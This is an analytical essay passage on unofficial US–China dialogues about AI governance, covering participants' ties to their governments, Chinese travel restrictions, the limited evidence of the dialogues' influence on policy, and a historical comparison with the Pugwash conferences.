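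In 2019 Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body that warned Congress about Chinese AI. That year a foundation he controls with his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund that passes money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private-equity group, according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an April 2024 report by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project. The watchdog's report lists Alibaba and Baidu among the investments. In 2021 the commission's final report used Hillhouse as an example of what Western countries were competing against.

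Hillhouse disputes this. A spokesperson told Quartz that the money went into a global portfolio of listed shares with no Chinese AI companies in it. Asked whether that was also true in 2019, the spokesperson eventually said that the portfolio had never had exposure to any "pure AI companies". That wording would not rule out Alibaba, which develops AI but makes most of its money elsewhere. Schmidt did not immediately respond to Quartz. His spokesperson had earlier told Bloomberg that a third-party manager chose a different holding, the Tencent and Alibaba shares that belonged to another family foundation.

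The watchdog also obtained emails in which a Schmidt Futures employee asked the commission's staff whom Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A staff member replied that they would be "happy to help out". The watchdog thinks this may have broken ethics rules on the use of government staff. But there is no evidence that Schmidt used his role for personal gain, according to a summary of Wired's *Eric Schmidt Warned Against China's AI Industry*.

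On that trip, in November 2019, he met Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to her center's summary, he told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy, and should allow it to develop AI. Two weeks earlier, his commission had warned Congress that strategic competitors would use AI to threaten Americans. A person can sincerely believe both, and the summary is the host's account, but it is awkward that Fu heard a more reassuring message than Congress did.

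It is also hard to tell which way Schmidt's investments would bias him. He has invested in American AI companies, which may gain from public spending to compete with China, while Chinese holdings would gain from calmer relations. A listener who knew about only one set could easily correct for the wrong bias.

Much of this became public because Schmidt held a federal post. The privacy group EPIC (2021) obtained records showing that his ethics disclosure was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no more than a dozen. Its lawsuit also forced the commission to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. If he had met Fu only as a private philanthropist, those disclosure rules would not have applied.

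### The Chinese participants and the state

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads, is Brookings' partner in its AI dialogue. Tsinghua is a state university. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025), university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, research priorities stay in line with national goals, and academics are often the main route by which policy ideas reach leaders. None of this shows what a particular professor thinks. The center also brings in people from outside Tsinghua. For its podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), its deputy director, Xiao Qian, invited scholars from Tongji and Fudan universities and a director from Alibaba's research institute to discuss track two.

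Fu has the strongest diplomatic credentials of the group. She led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, and at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, as Concordia AI reported. She has also publicly disagreed with Bengio, who has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. In 2025 she argued that openness makes problems easier to find, but conceded that open models may be easier to misuse. Her argument suits China, home to many leading developers of open models. It is also close to Solaiman's, so it can't show on its own whether Fu was speaking for her government.

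Fu became the public champion of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. She described it as "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not determine which part of the government supports the association or how. They found no separate staff or budget for it, as it is a network of existing institutions. It mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, unlike its English name.

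Some of its members are part of the state. The China Center for Information Industry Development sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides research to the government and has a branch that serves the military industry. It has also taken part in track-two dialogues on the digital economy. Few Americans would consider staff from a US Commerce Department research office to be private persons at such a meeting. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organizations, so Americans must be careful about what they share with it.

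Xi sent Andrew Yao, who heads Tsinghua's College of AI, a public letter praising his scientific work. Yao is also one of the bluntest of the Chinese scientists. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, while the government was mainly promoting AI for economic growth. Official favor may have made it safer for him to give this unwelcome warning in public. Xue Lan, his Tsinghua colleague and an IDAIS signatory, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and has chaired an advisory body for the science ministry. Zeng Yi, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance.

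Concordia AI, the Beijing-based organization that ran the 2024 forum, has looser publicly documented ties to the government. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government opened the forum, which was part of a conference where China's premier also spoke. This shows that officials were comfortable with Concordia's work, but not that they direct it. Still, an organization in Beijing could hardly continue such work if officials objected.

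### Limits on travel and contact

The Chinese government has tightened its control over AI experts' travel, mostly for people in business. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travelers might reveal secrets or that another country might detain them as bargaining chips, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Those who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

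By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before travelling abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (The Straits Times). Prominent university researchers had faced restrictions for years. In September the government extended the approval rule to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026). New exit-ban rules took effect on 15 September for people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

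None of these reports names Yao, Fu or any other regular participant in the dialogues. The rules are more likely to affect who can join. Engineers from the largest Chinese developers were already missing from the Geneva talks, and the rules make it harder for them to attend a meeting abroad. Organizers may respond by meeting in China, where they may need approval for the topics and the foreign guests.

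Limits on what people can safely discuss are harder to document. The South China Morning Post cited US State Department officials as saying that Chinese academics had canceled visits because China's Ministry of State Security had publicly linked academic exchanges to espionage. Those officials represent a rival government, but Jia's complaint about approvals, which came from inside the Chinese system, also described exchanges that fell through.

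### Do private Westerners face representatives of a one-party state?

Critics of the dialogues object that an American professor attends on her own behalf, while her Chinese counterpart may have needed permission to attend and may have to report back afterwards. In their view, the Chinese government can learn about opinion in the United States from whatever the American concedes, and can disown anything the Chinese participant concedes.

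Ministry-linked Chinese bodies join track-two talks, and the Communist Party's International Department hosts a track 1.5 dialogue itself. Cai points out in *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting* that the department normally plays a central role in China's dealings with North Korea. A Chinese participant who angers the authorities also risks much more than an American who angers the White House. But approval to attend doesn't prove that officials decided what the participant would say, and nobody has produced any instructions given to a Chinese participant in an AI dialogue.

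The American side is also less private than critics assume, as the retired officers' trip in 2023 showed. Track-two delegations "typically have the blessing of the governments", according to *Scott Rozelle Joins Track Two Diplomacy Efforts on Scholarly Exchange*, from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute. The Chinese authorities seem to worry about the opposite mismatch. They restrict their AI experts' travel partly because they expect the experts to give away too much.

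Defenders' stronger reply is that Chinese participants are worth meeting because they are close to power. According to Zhuang in *China-US relations*, after Chinese scholars visited Washington for a conference on academic exchange, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America met the American delegation in Beijing. A Chinese dissident could talk more freely but couldn't have arranged that meeting. Even a vetted remark suggests what the government is willing to let foreigners hear. An unvetted American may be more candid but tell the Chinese side less about what Washington will do.

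This reply works only if the participants are close to the right officials. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions of AI, and in mid-2025 they saw few signs that the association would test Chinese models or have other domestic duties. A Westerner who meets its leaders may get good access to the people who present China's position abroad, but much less to those who could make a Chinese developer delay a release. The asymmetry makes "unofficial" a misleading word for some Chinese participants. It is therefore a good reason to ask what each of them can influence, but not to stay away.

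### Who is missing?

Legislators are mostly absent from these dialogues, though some have made their own trips to China. Staff from an American think tank visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI. During their visit, news broke that Senator Steve Daines would lead a bipartisan congressional delegation to the same two cities, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. The think tank saw his trip as a sign that talking to China about AI serves American interests. But holding separate meetings doesn't inform legislators of what the experts proposed.

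Trade unions and civil-liberties groups are hard to find in published accounts of the dialogues, even though the subjects concern them. Singer and colleagues note that when the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, its official explanation listed risks to employment and privacy. IDAIS has concentrated on catastrophic risks. A union official might ask why it leaves out job loss, the AI risk her members are most likely to face.

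A civil-liberties lawyer would probably ask what "safety" covers. Chinese institutions that test AI models check for both dangerous chemistry advice and outputs that the government thinks harm the country's image. If Western experts endorse shared safety testing without separating the two, they could make censorship somewhat more respectable. Technical experts may well notice this, but it isn't their job to object.

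The Chinese public isn't represented either, even when a participant is close to the leadership, because Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials whom Fu or Xue might persuade. Tsinghua's center and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations have held a "People's Dialogue" that included participants from business, the arts and sports, according to China Services Info's *More China-US exchanges sought*. The event included a wider range of people, but the organizers still invited them.

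Other countries would have to live with the results too. Edelman said that countries with fewer resources feel like "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI and want to be involved. The United Nations could include their governments, though by his account an intergovernmental forum would usually exclude companies and civil society. He expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. Most of the people whom an AI disaster could harm live in other countries, though the United States and China may each have more at stake than any other single country.

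## How much do the dialogues influence governments?

How accountable a dialogue should be depends partly on how much it influences policy. Voters have more reason to ask who chose the speakers at a private meeting on AI if the meeting determines which ideas a government considers. It therefore makes sense to look at the evidence on influence before arguing over who should authorize the talks.

The people who know most about the dialogues' influence are not neutral, because they have given time or money to the meetings and would like to think that something came of them. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public Brookings webinar about its dialogue with Tsinghua. In it, Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the dialogue, said that progress on keeping nuclear weapons under human control "came from the publication of a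 common glossary", which the participants had written. He may be right, but as a funder he has an interest in the dialogue's success.

### How an idea gets from a private meeting into policy

An idea usually moves from an unofficial dialogue into policy in several steps, and it can fail at any of them. Participants first try the idea out, which in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue they do partly through invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and she deliberately left unclear whether China or the United States was at fault. When the participants met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One of the earliest scenarios involved AI and nuclear weapons, which Schneider had worried might be too sensitive.

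The two teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks the memos undercut one argument for rushing military AI into use. The argument is that the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will cut corners anyway, so there is little point in being careful alone. The participants published nothing for the first few years, so they could drop an idea without anyone outside noticing.

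Next, participants tell officials what they have learned, sometimes very informally. The anonymous former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand meeting described going to see old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. The former official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive sooner.

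An official who likes the idea then has to persuade superiors and raise it with the other government. The same former official believes that much of this work happened through track-two dialogues before the November 2023 summit, where Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Without the dialogues, in this official's view, AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's seven planned results, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but AI had been in the headlines for a year by then, and the White House had little need for private experts to tell it that the subject mattered.

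Finally, the governments adopt the idea, change it or drop it. Only adoption leaves much evidence, because people remember successful ideas and their inventors talk about them. Nobody seems to count the ideas that officials heard and ignored. A list of successes will therefore make the dialogues look more influential than they are.

The dialogues also take ideas from governments. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary had an official model. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said at the webinar that the participants took encouragement from a glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

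### Statements, jobs and shared vocabulary

A published statement can reach officials without a private briefing. In April 2024, a month before the first official AI talks, Brookings published an article promising that its team and Tsinghua's would support both governments. Influence through published texts is the easiest kind to check, because the texts are dated and anyone can compare them with what governments did later, but they also reach many officials who never act on them.

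Participants can carry an idea into government themselves if a president later appoints them. They then don't need to brief anyone, and the idea may never be recorded as the product of a dialogue. This route is plausible but hard to document. The better-known moves are from government into the AI dialogues, as with Beran and with Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who leads the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

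Shared vocabulary probably influences governments more slowly than either. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge policymakers need from it. Haas argued in 1992 that governments facing a technical problem they don't understand turn to such networks and can then adopt their framing of it.

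The Brookings–Tsinghua participants have developed a common vocabulary. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined their terminology group in September 2023, said that when they discussed a phrase like "meaningful human control", they wanted both to agree on a definition and to see how each country's technical traditions and fears shaped its understanding. Xiao described a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts who contributed even when they couldn't attend. But Haas's experts also share beliefs about how the world works, and the two teams differed on a basic matter. Ryan Hass of Brookings said that the Chinese participants were more skeptical about when artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking) would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all.

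The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of strategic-studies institutes founded in 1993, offers a well-documented example of governments adopting text from an unofficial dialogue. One of its working groups wrote a definition of "preventive diplomacy" and a set of principles for it. *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010) reports that the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments from the region discuss security, adopted them in 2001. Researchers can compare the working group's text with the official one, which they can't do for the best-known claims about US–China dialogues.

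### The military talks that resumed in 2023

Beran's account of how the two militaries started talking again is the strongest of these claims, because she was in government when it floated its ideas in track-two dialogues and she knew what it wanted from them. The talks also did resume. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that defense officials from both countries met at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, carrying out a decision that Biden and Xi had made the previous November.

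This is good evidence that officials used the dialogues, but weaker evidence that the dialogues changed the outcome. Beran's account to NPR, which KPBS carried, leaves out which dialogues the officials used and how the Chinese participants responded. She also has some reason to speak well of track two dialogues, since she is about to lead an organization that runs them.

Beijing may have wanted the talks back for its own reasons. At the end of October 2023, Alex Neill of the Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, already saw a "window of opportunity" for the American military to reach senior Chinese officers (The Washington Times, 2023). Other analysts in the same article warned that the Chinese military had used such contacts to play on fears of war and win concessions. If they are right, a dialogue can influence Washington and leave it worse off.

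Even on Beran's account, the US government had most of the influence and was using private meetings to find out what Beijing would accept. A voter who disliked the result would have a stronger complaint against the Biden administration than against the private participants.

### The retired officers in Beijing

According to The Wire China, Pentagon and White House officials asked the retired officers who went to Beijing in November 2023 to probe Chinese intentions a week before Biden met Xi. The officials presumably thought the channel was useful, but their request doesn't show that the officers learned anything new or that Biden acted on what they learned.

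Several other groups were meeting at about the same time. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took four recently retired three- and four-star generals to Beijing that month to meet five Chinese counterparts for three days, according to the center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024). This may be the same trip, although the accounts give different numbers. From 7 to 9 November, former officials, academics and business leaders from both countries met in San Francisco, according to the Aspen Institute's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2023* (2023). The Chinese host was the Communist Party's Central Party School. If Biden went into the summit with a better idea of what Xi wanted, any of these meetings could be the reason, as could the work of his own diplomats and intelligence agencies.

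Presidents have used private travelers this way before. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger each went to Beijing in late 1989, months after the Tiananmen crackdown. They had President George H. W. Bush's blessing, even though his administration had formally banned high-level visits, according to Shi in *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?* People believed Nixon carried a personal message from Bush. Such visitors carried weight in Beijing mostly because the president backed them.

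The claim that officials used the retired officers is therefore well supported, but there is little to show that the trip affected policy.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Jack Shanahan makes the most ambitious claim, that the 2024 statement was possible only because of years of quiet track-two dialogue. Kahl claimed less at the Brookings webinar. He said participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud that Biden and Xi "endorsed this principle".

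The official record credits governments for the steps taken on AI. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout presents this and other steps on AI as building on a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and on the two countries' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations. But Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the official talks of May 2024 "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast. Both the White House and Hass have some interest in favoring the talks they were involved in.

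Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters after the meeting. One pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to Chinese decision-making. He said only that the two governments now had this agreement and had not had it at their 2023 summit (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

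Sullivan's failure to mention track two proves little, because governments rarely share credit. The timing is more of a problem for Shanahan. If China refused a similar commitment in early autumn and accepted one in November, years of dialogue can't by themselves explain what changed in between. China may have disliked the Seoul text for some other reason, in which case there was less of a change to explain.

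The commitment also required fairly little of either government. Sullivan called human control a "straightforward proposition" and said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The two governments could plausibly have agreed on the statement without years of private preparation. But they had to mean roughly the same thing by "human control", and a dialogue whose participants had spent years on definitions could have helped with that. The glossary came out in August 2024, about three months before the statement, but nobody has shown that the negotiators used it.

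Track two may well have helped, and two experienced participants think it did. But the evidence falls well short of supporting Shanahan's "only possible" claim, since we don't know that the governments would have failed without track two.

### What would settle it

Influence is hard to establish in all three cases because most of the witnesses took part in the dialogue, the records are closed, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Claims that Pugwash helped bring about nuclear treaties are hard to verify for the same reasons.

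Testimony from an official who took no part in a dialogue but remembers changing position because of it would be better evidence than another participant's recollection. A memo from the time would be better still, especially a Chinese one, as would a private text containing an unusual idea that later appeared in an official agreement. The idea has to be unusual because many people can think of an obvious one independently. In October 2025, for example, the delegates to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' digital-economy dialogue asked for official talks on AI safety, and in May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume their AI dialogue. That match is weak evidence of influence because plenty of other people wanted official talks. The delegates also proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers. If that proposal appeared in an official text,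 coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

Some proposals now on record could help test whether the dialogues influence governments. According to Concordia AI, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggested in May 2026 extending the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. Governments might include other nuclear powers anyway, since that is a fairly obvious next step. If they adopted procedures that closely matched Sun's, that would be stronger evidence of influence.

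Researchers could also look at periods when the private talks continued and the official ones didn't. Brookings and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The governments held no official AI dialogue between those dates. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls the gap of more than two years in official talks remarkable. In 2024, an article in China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, had claimed that track two laid "an important foundation" for official dialogue. If so, the governments didn't build on it for a long time, and the gap ended only after a meeting of the two presidents. The private rounds may still have made the new talks easier to arrange, but they weren't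 enough to start them.

### What practitioners concede

Some participants in unofficial exchanges claim less than Shanahan does. Scott Kennedy told NPR that the exchanges give each side "a sort of road map" of the other's views and likely reactions, but can't solve the giant problems on their own. At the Brookings webinar, Xiao admitted that tension between the two countries had limited her dialogue's progress and that new sanctions made it harder to meet.

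Suisheng Zhao of the University of Denver is even more skeptical. He called unofficial exchanges "icing on the cake" if leaders decide to improve relations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Unofficial exchanges soared ahead of Xi-Biden meeting to smooth path for talks*. By his account, Washington and Beijing had already decided to open relations when they made use of the table-tennis visits of the early 1970s, which people often credit with the opening. Colin Bradford of Brookings expected no immediate effect from a meeting of think tanks but thought new concepts might help officials think a little differently.

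Americans also have trouble seeing what happens on the Chinese side. Michael Pillsbury, a prominent China hawk, called Chinese decision-making a "black box" after attending a forum in Beijing in October 2023. A researcher there, from a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, remarked that Beijing hadn't supported Russia's military efforts, and that the war in Ukraine would look different if it had. Pillsbury took this as a warning that China could still send military aid. He may have been right, but the researcher could also have been giving a personal opinion. An American who reports such a remark to Washington can't be sure who, if anyone, sent the message.

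Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than its predecessors did. If so, fewer proposals will get past the briefing stage. These are participants' impressions, and a count of briefings would be stronger evidence. The administration still agreed with Beijing in May 2026 to open an official AI dialogue, which suggests that a government can choose official talks without paying much attention to unofficial ones.

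### The autonomy dilemma

Participants who want more influence can move closer to officials, but they lose some independence. Herman Kraft, who studied track-two networks in Southeast Asia, called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article that Ball and Kwa reprint. Closeness gives participants privileged information and a chance to influence policy directly, but also a reason to avoid saying what ministers don't want to hear.

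Kraft's main example is ASEAN-ISIS, a group of Southeast Asian think tanks whose representatives had met the region's foreign ministers every year since 1993. In 1997 some members drafted a statement criticizing Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Others objected that the statement broke the principle that Southeast Asian countries do not interfere in each other's affairs. The draft reached some foreign ministers, but the group never issued it. Some of the newer member institutes were government agencies.

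CSCAP made a similar concession to secure China's participation. It was set up partly because a private forum seemed a safe place to discuss Taiwan. China refused to join unless the subject stayed off the agenda, and the other members gave in. In a 2009 postscript, Kraft reported that the Chinese members were still setting conditions for scholars from Taiwan, including a list of people approved in advance.

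The dilemma also makes influence harder to measure. Sheldon Simon, who studied CSCAP, found that its experts tended to limit their ideas to what they believed governments would accept. If participants propose only what officials are already inclined to do, officials will adopt many of their proposals, and the dialogue will look influential even though it changes very little.

Participants in the AI dialogues face the same temptation. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Anyone who values those meetings has a reason not to bring back a proposal that the Pentagon would strongly oppose. No public evidence shows that any of them held back, though a participant who did would be unlikely to say so publicly.

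Kraft hoped that track-two experts would work with activists and non-governmental organizations, who were freer to criticize governments. But he admitted that these critics lacked an audience that could act on their criticism. By 2009 CSCAP had instead moved closer to governments. Its reports had gained a prominent place in official meetings, and even members who saw the drawbacks wanted closer ties. An AI dialogue that did the same might well gain influence, but it would become less likely to tell officials that they were wrong.

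## How was Pugwash supervised, and what did it achieve?

The scientists who founded the Pugwash conferences had to choose between independence and closeness to officials about sixty years before the organizers of the AI dialogues did. Historians have since read the founders' letters and the handwritten minutes of their meetings, so outsiders have much better evidence for judging Pugwash than for judging any AI dialogue.

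The conferences grew out of a manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it just before he died. The signatories warned that hydrogen bombs could end the human race and called on scientists to meet to discuss how to prevent a nuclear war. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that Russell and his colleagues at first found that condition unacceptable. They accepted the offer only after the Suez crisis of 1956 had ruined their plan to meet in New Delhi.

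Twenty-two participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, came to Pugwash in July 1957. About 70% were physicists, and some had helped to build the first atomic bomb. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat, who ran the conferences for many years, thought the meeting was more likely than not to break up in disagreement. But he recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that the participants agreed on most of the agenda and decided to continue.

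The official count of 22 attendees leaves out Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist who appears in the group photograph. The organizers didn't count him because they wanted the meeting to look closer to the political center than it was. So even the first published account of who attended was slightly misleading, for a reason the public would have wanted to know.

A small Continuing Committee then took charge. It decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, estimate that about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967. None of them was formally a member, so they had no formal vote to remove the leadership.

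### The patron

Eaton alone paid for the first two conferences. His assistant's office also typed the papers, compiled the proceedings and sent them to past participants and heads of government. Other money was hard to find. When the committee asked for donations to cover Americans' travel to the third conference, in Austria in 1958, about a dozen donors gave a total of $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton.

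Cyrus Eaton had offered to stay anonymous, but he was soon talking about the conferences in almost every interview. On national television in May 1958, he called American domestic surveillance more extensive than Hitler's. He wrote for the front page of Pravda, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. He also kept holding his own gatherings under the name Pugwash, so newspapers routinely confused them with the scientists' conferences and attributed his opinions to the scientists.

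The evidence suggests that Eaton's money gave him very little control over what the scientists said. In September 1959 he urged them by telegram to endorse Nikita Khrushchev's proposals for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American on the committee, refused, arguing that Pugwash could bring scientists from both sides together only if it favored neither. But Eaton's money considerably damaged the scientists' reputation by making accusations of Soviet sympathies easy to believe. It may also have discouraged other donors, some of whom assumed that Pugwash already had enough.

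The committee hesitated to break with Eaton. At a meeting in June 1960, its members worried about his influence with the press and officials, and the British physicist Cecil Powell wanted to avoid "any formal break". The three American members lost patience that September, after a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department wouldn't admit Chinese physicists. They published a letter listing the conferences he had paid for and denying that he had ever decided their content. They wrote that from then on he could attend only as a guest. The October 1960 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) carried a similar account, which noted that the committee had raised most of the money for the 1958 conference from other sources.

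That was a reasonably full disclosure of who had funded what, but it came three years late, and mainly because Eaton had become an embarrassment. The Soviet members thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. The committee had also decided to remove Eaton's assistant, Betty Royon, from her secretarial role. It chose Vladimir Pavlichenko, a Soviet translator whom Sachse identifies as a KGB officer, to replace her for the Moscow conference.

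### What the governments knew

The organizers described their meetings as "private but not secret". They kept journalists out and imposed what Kraft and Sachse call Chatham House rules, but sent the proceedings to heads of state. Governments could therefore follow the discussions fairly well, while voters had to rely on short, very careful public statements.

This arrangement suited the role Rabinowitch had in mind. He wrote to Rotblat in May 1959 that scientists who wanted to rouse public opinion could ignore doubts about their respectability, but those who wanted to carry messages between governments needed the trust of the "establishments". He preferred the second aim. He hoped to recruit people such as a strategist from the RAND Corporation and a former director of British naval intelligence, and thought the private meetings could do without some of Pugwash's most outspoken scientists.

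The US government only gradually came to support Pugwash. At the committee's meeting in September 1960, Jerome Wiesner, an electronics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the Americans had been trying for two years to win their government's support and might now be about to get it. He and the economist Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference at the end of that year, and both later advised President Kennedy. More government advisers attended the conferences of 1961 and 1962.

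British officials at first dismissed the Pugwash conferences as "communist front gatherings". They then asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for the Moscow conference. By 1962 the Foreign Office was backing two conferences in England, and Sachse reports that it tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what its members said.

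Ministers and presidential advisers thus exercised a kind of informal supervision over Pugwash, in which legislators had no part. This supervision also put pressure on the scientists' independence. Rotblat wrote that once Western governments had decided Pugwash was genuine, they tried to use it for their own purposes, as the Soviet government had. He believed Pugwash resisted both sides, though he was not a neutral judge of his own success.

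### The charges in Congress

Congress's scrutiny was open and hostile, and came mostly from the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee. Senator Thomas Dodd led the attack there on Pugwash and on Eaton, whom he also threatened with the Logan Act. The subcommittee could compel testimony. In June 1960 it ordered the chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's manifesto, to name the people who had helped him campaign against nuclear testing, but he refused.

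In 1961 the subcommittee's staff published a 139-page study of the conferences, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash conferences* (1961). They claimed that communists had exploited the meetings, but they concentrated on Eaton, to whom they gave twelve pages, and on Russell, whom they accused of setting an anti-American tone. Eaton openly sympathized with the Soviet government, but this was poor evidence of what physicists had said to each other in private, particularly as the Americans had publicly broken with him the year before.

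According to a letter from Eaton, Dodd went further on a Cleveland television station in June 1961, saying that the Soviet scientists were all political tools of an international conspiracy and had deceived the Americans who met them. The letter is summarized in *Record Detail for 117528* in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's archive. In 1964 the subcommittee's staff returned to the subject in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, which dealt with Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament.

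In 1980 the House Intelligence Committee received a report making a similar charge, that Soviet delegates had used Pugwash to spread propaganda. *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980) records two hearings the committee held that February, though it is uncertain whether they covered the charge against Pugwash. The committee also released a CIA study of Soviet "dirty tricks" while Congress was debating whether to give the CIA more freedom to conduct covert operations, as the U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) noted. The agency therefore had a reason to stress the Soviet threat, which is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the agency's findings wrong.

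### How Moscow chose and watched its delegates

Historians have since confirmed much of what the critics said. According to Kraft and Sachse, communist governments chose participants they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Sachse adds that the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee attended only with their leaders' permission, and sometimes at their leaders' request. Pavlichenko went with them, and his presence affected what they could say. A Soviet scientist could still speak more freely on a walk with a trusted Western colleague, though.

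Pavlichenko attended Pugwash from its first conference in 1957. In a letter to her father, *Anne Eaton on 1957 conference* (1957), Cyrus Eaton's hostess and future wife counted four arrivals from Moscow. Rotblat's caption to the group photograph names three Soviet scientists and Pavlichenko.

A late-1950s survey of scientists also suggests how closely Soviet participants kept to the official line. The organizers sent out 35,000 questionnaires. Only 20% of Western recipients replied, and most of them wanted small meetings on specific problems. In the Soviet Union 83% replied, and an overwhelming majority wanted large public meetings to influence world opinion, which was also what their government wanted. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the Soviet part of the survey and probably counted the answers too. Some respondents may have sincerely agreed with their leaders, but any who disagreed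 would have found it difficult to say so.

Rotblat gave a more flattering account of the delegates. He wrote that the Academy wanted its participants to match the Westerners in stature and therefore sent its best scientists, including the physicists Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm, who were "not afraid to speak their mind". This is compatible with the historians' findings, since a government can choose eminent people and still watch them closely.

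Rotblat answered the charge of propaganda by saying that the Soviet government tried to use Pugwash and failed. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, formally asked the committee to send delegates to a world disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the invitation because he considered the congress an obvious propaganda exercise, and the committee turned it down. Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it. In a 1998 lecture Rotblat conceded that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but he said that most were genuine scientists.

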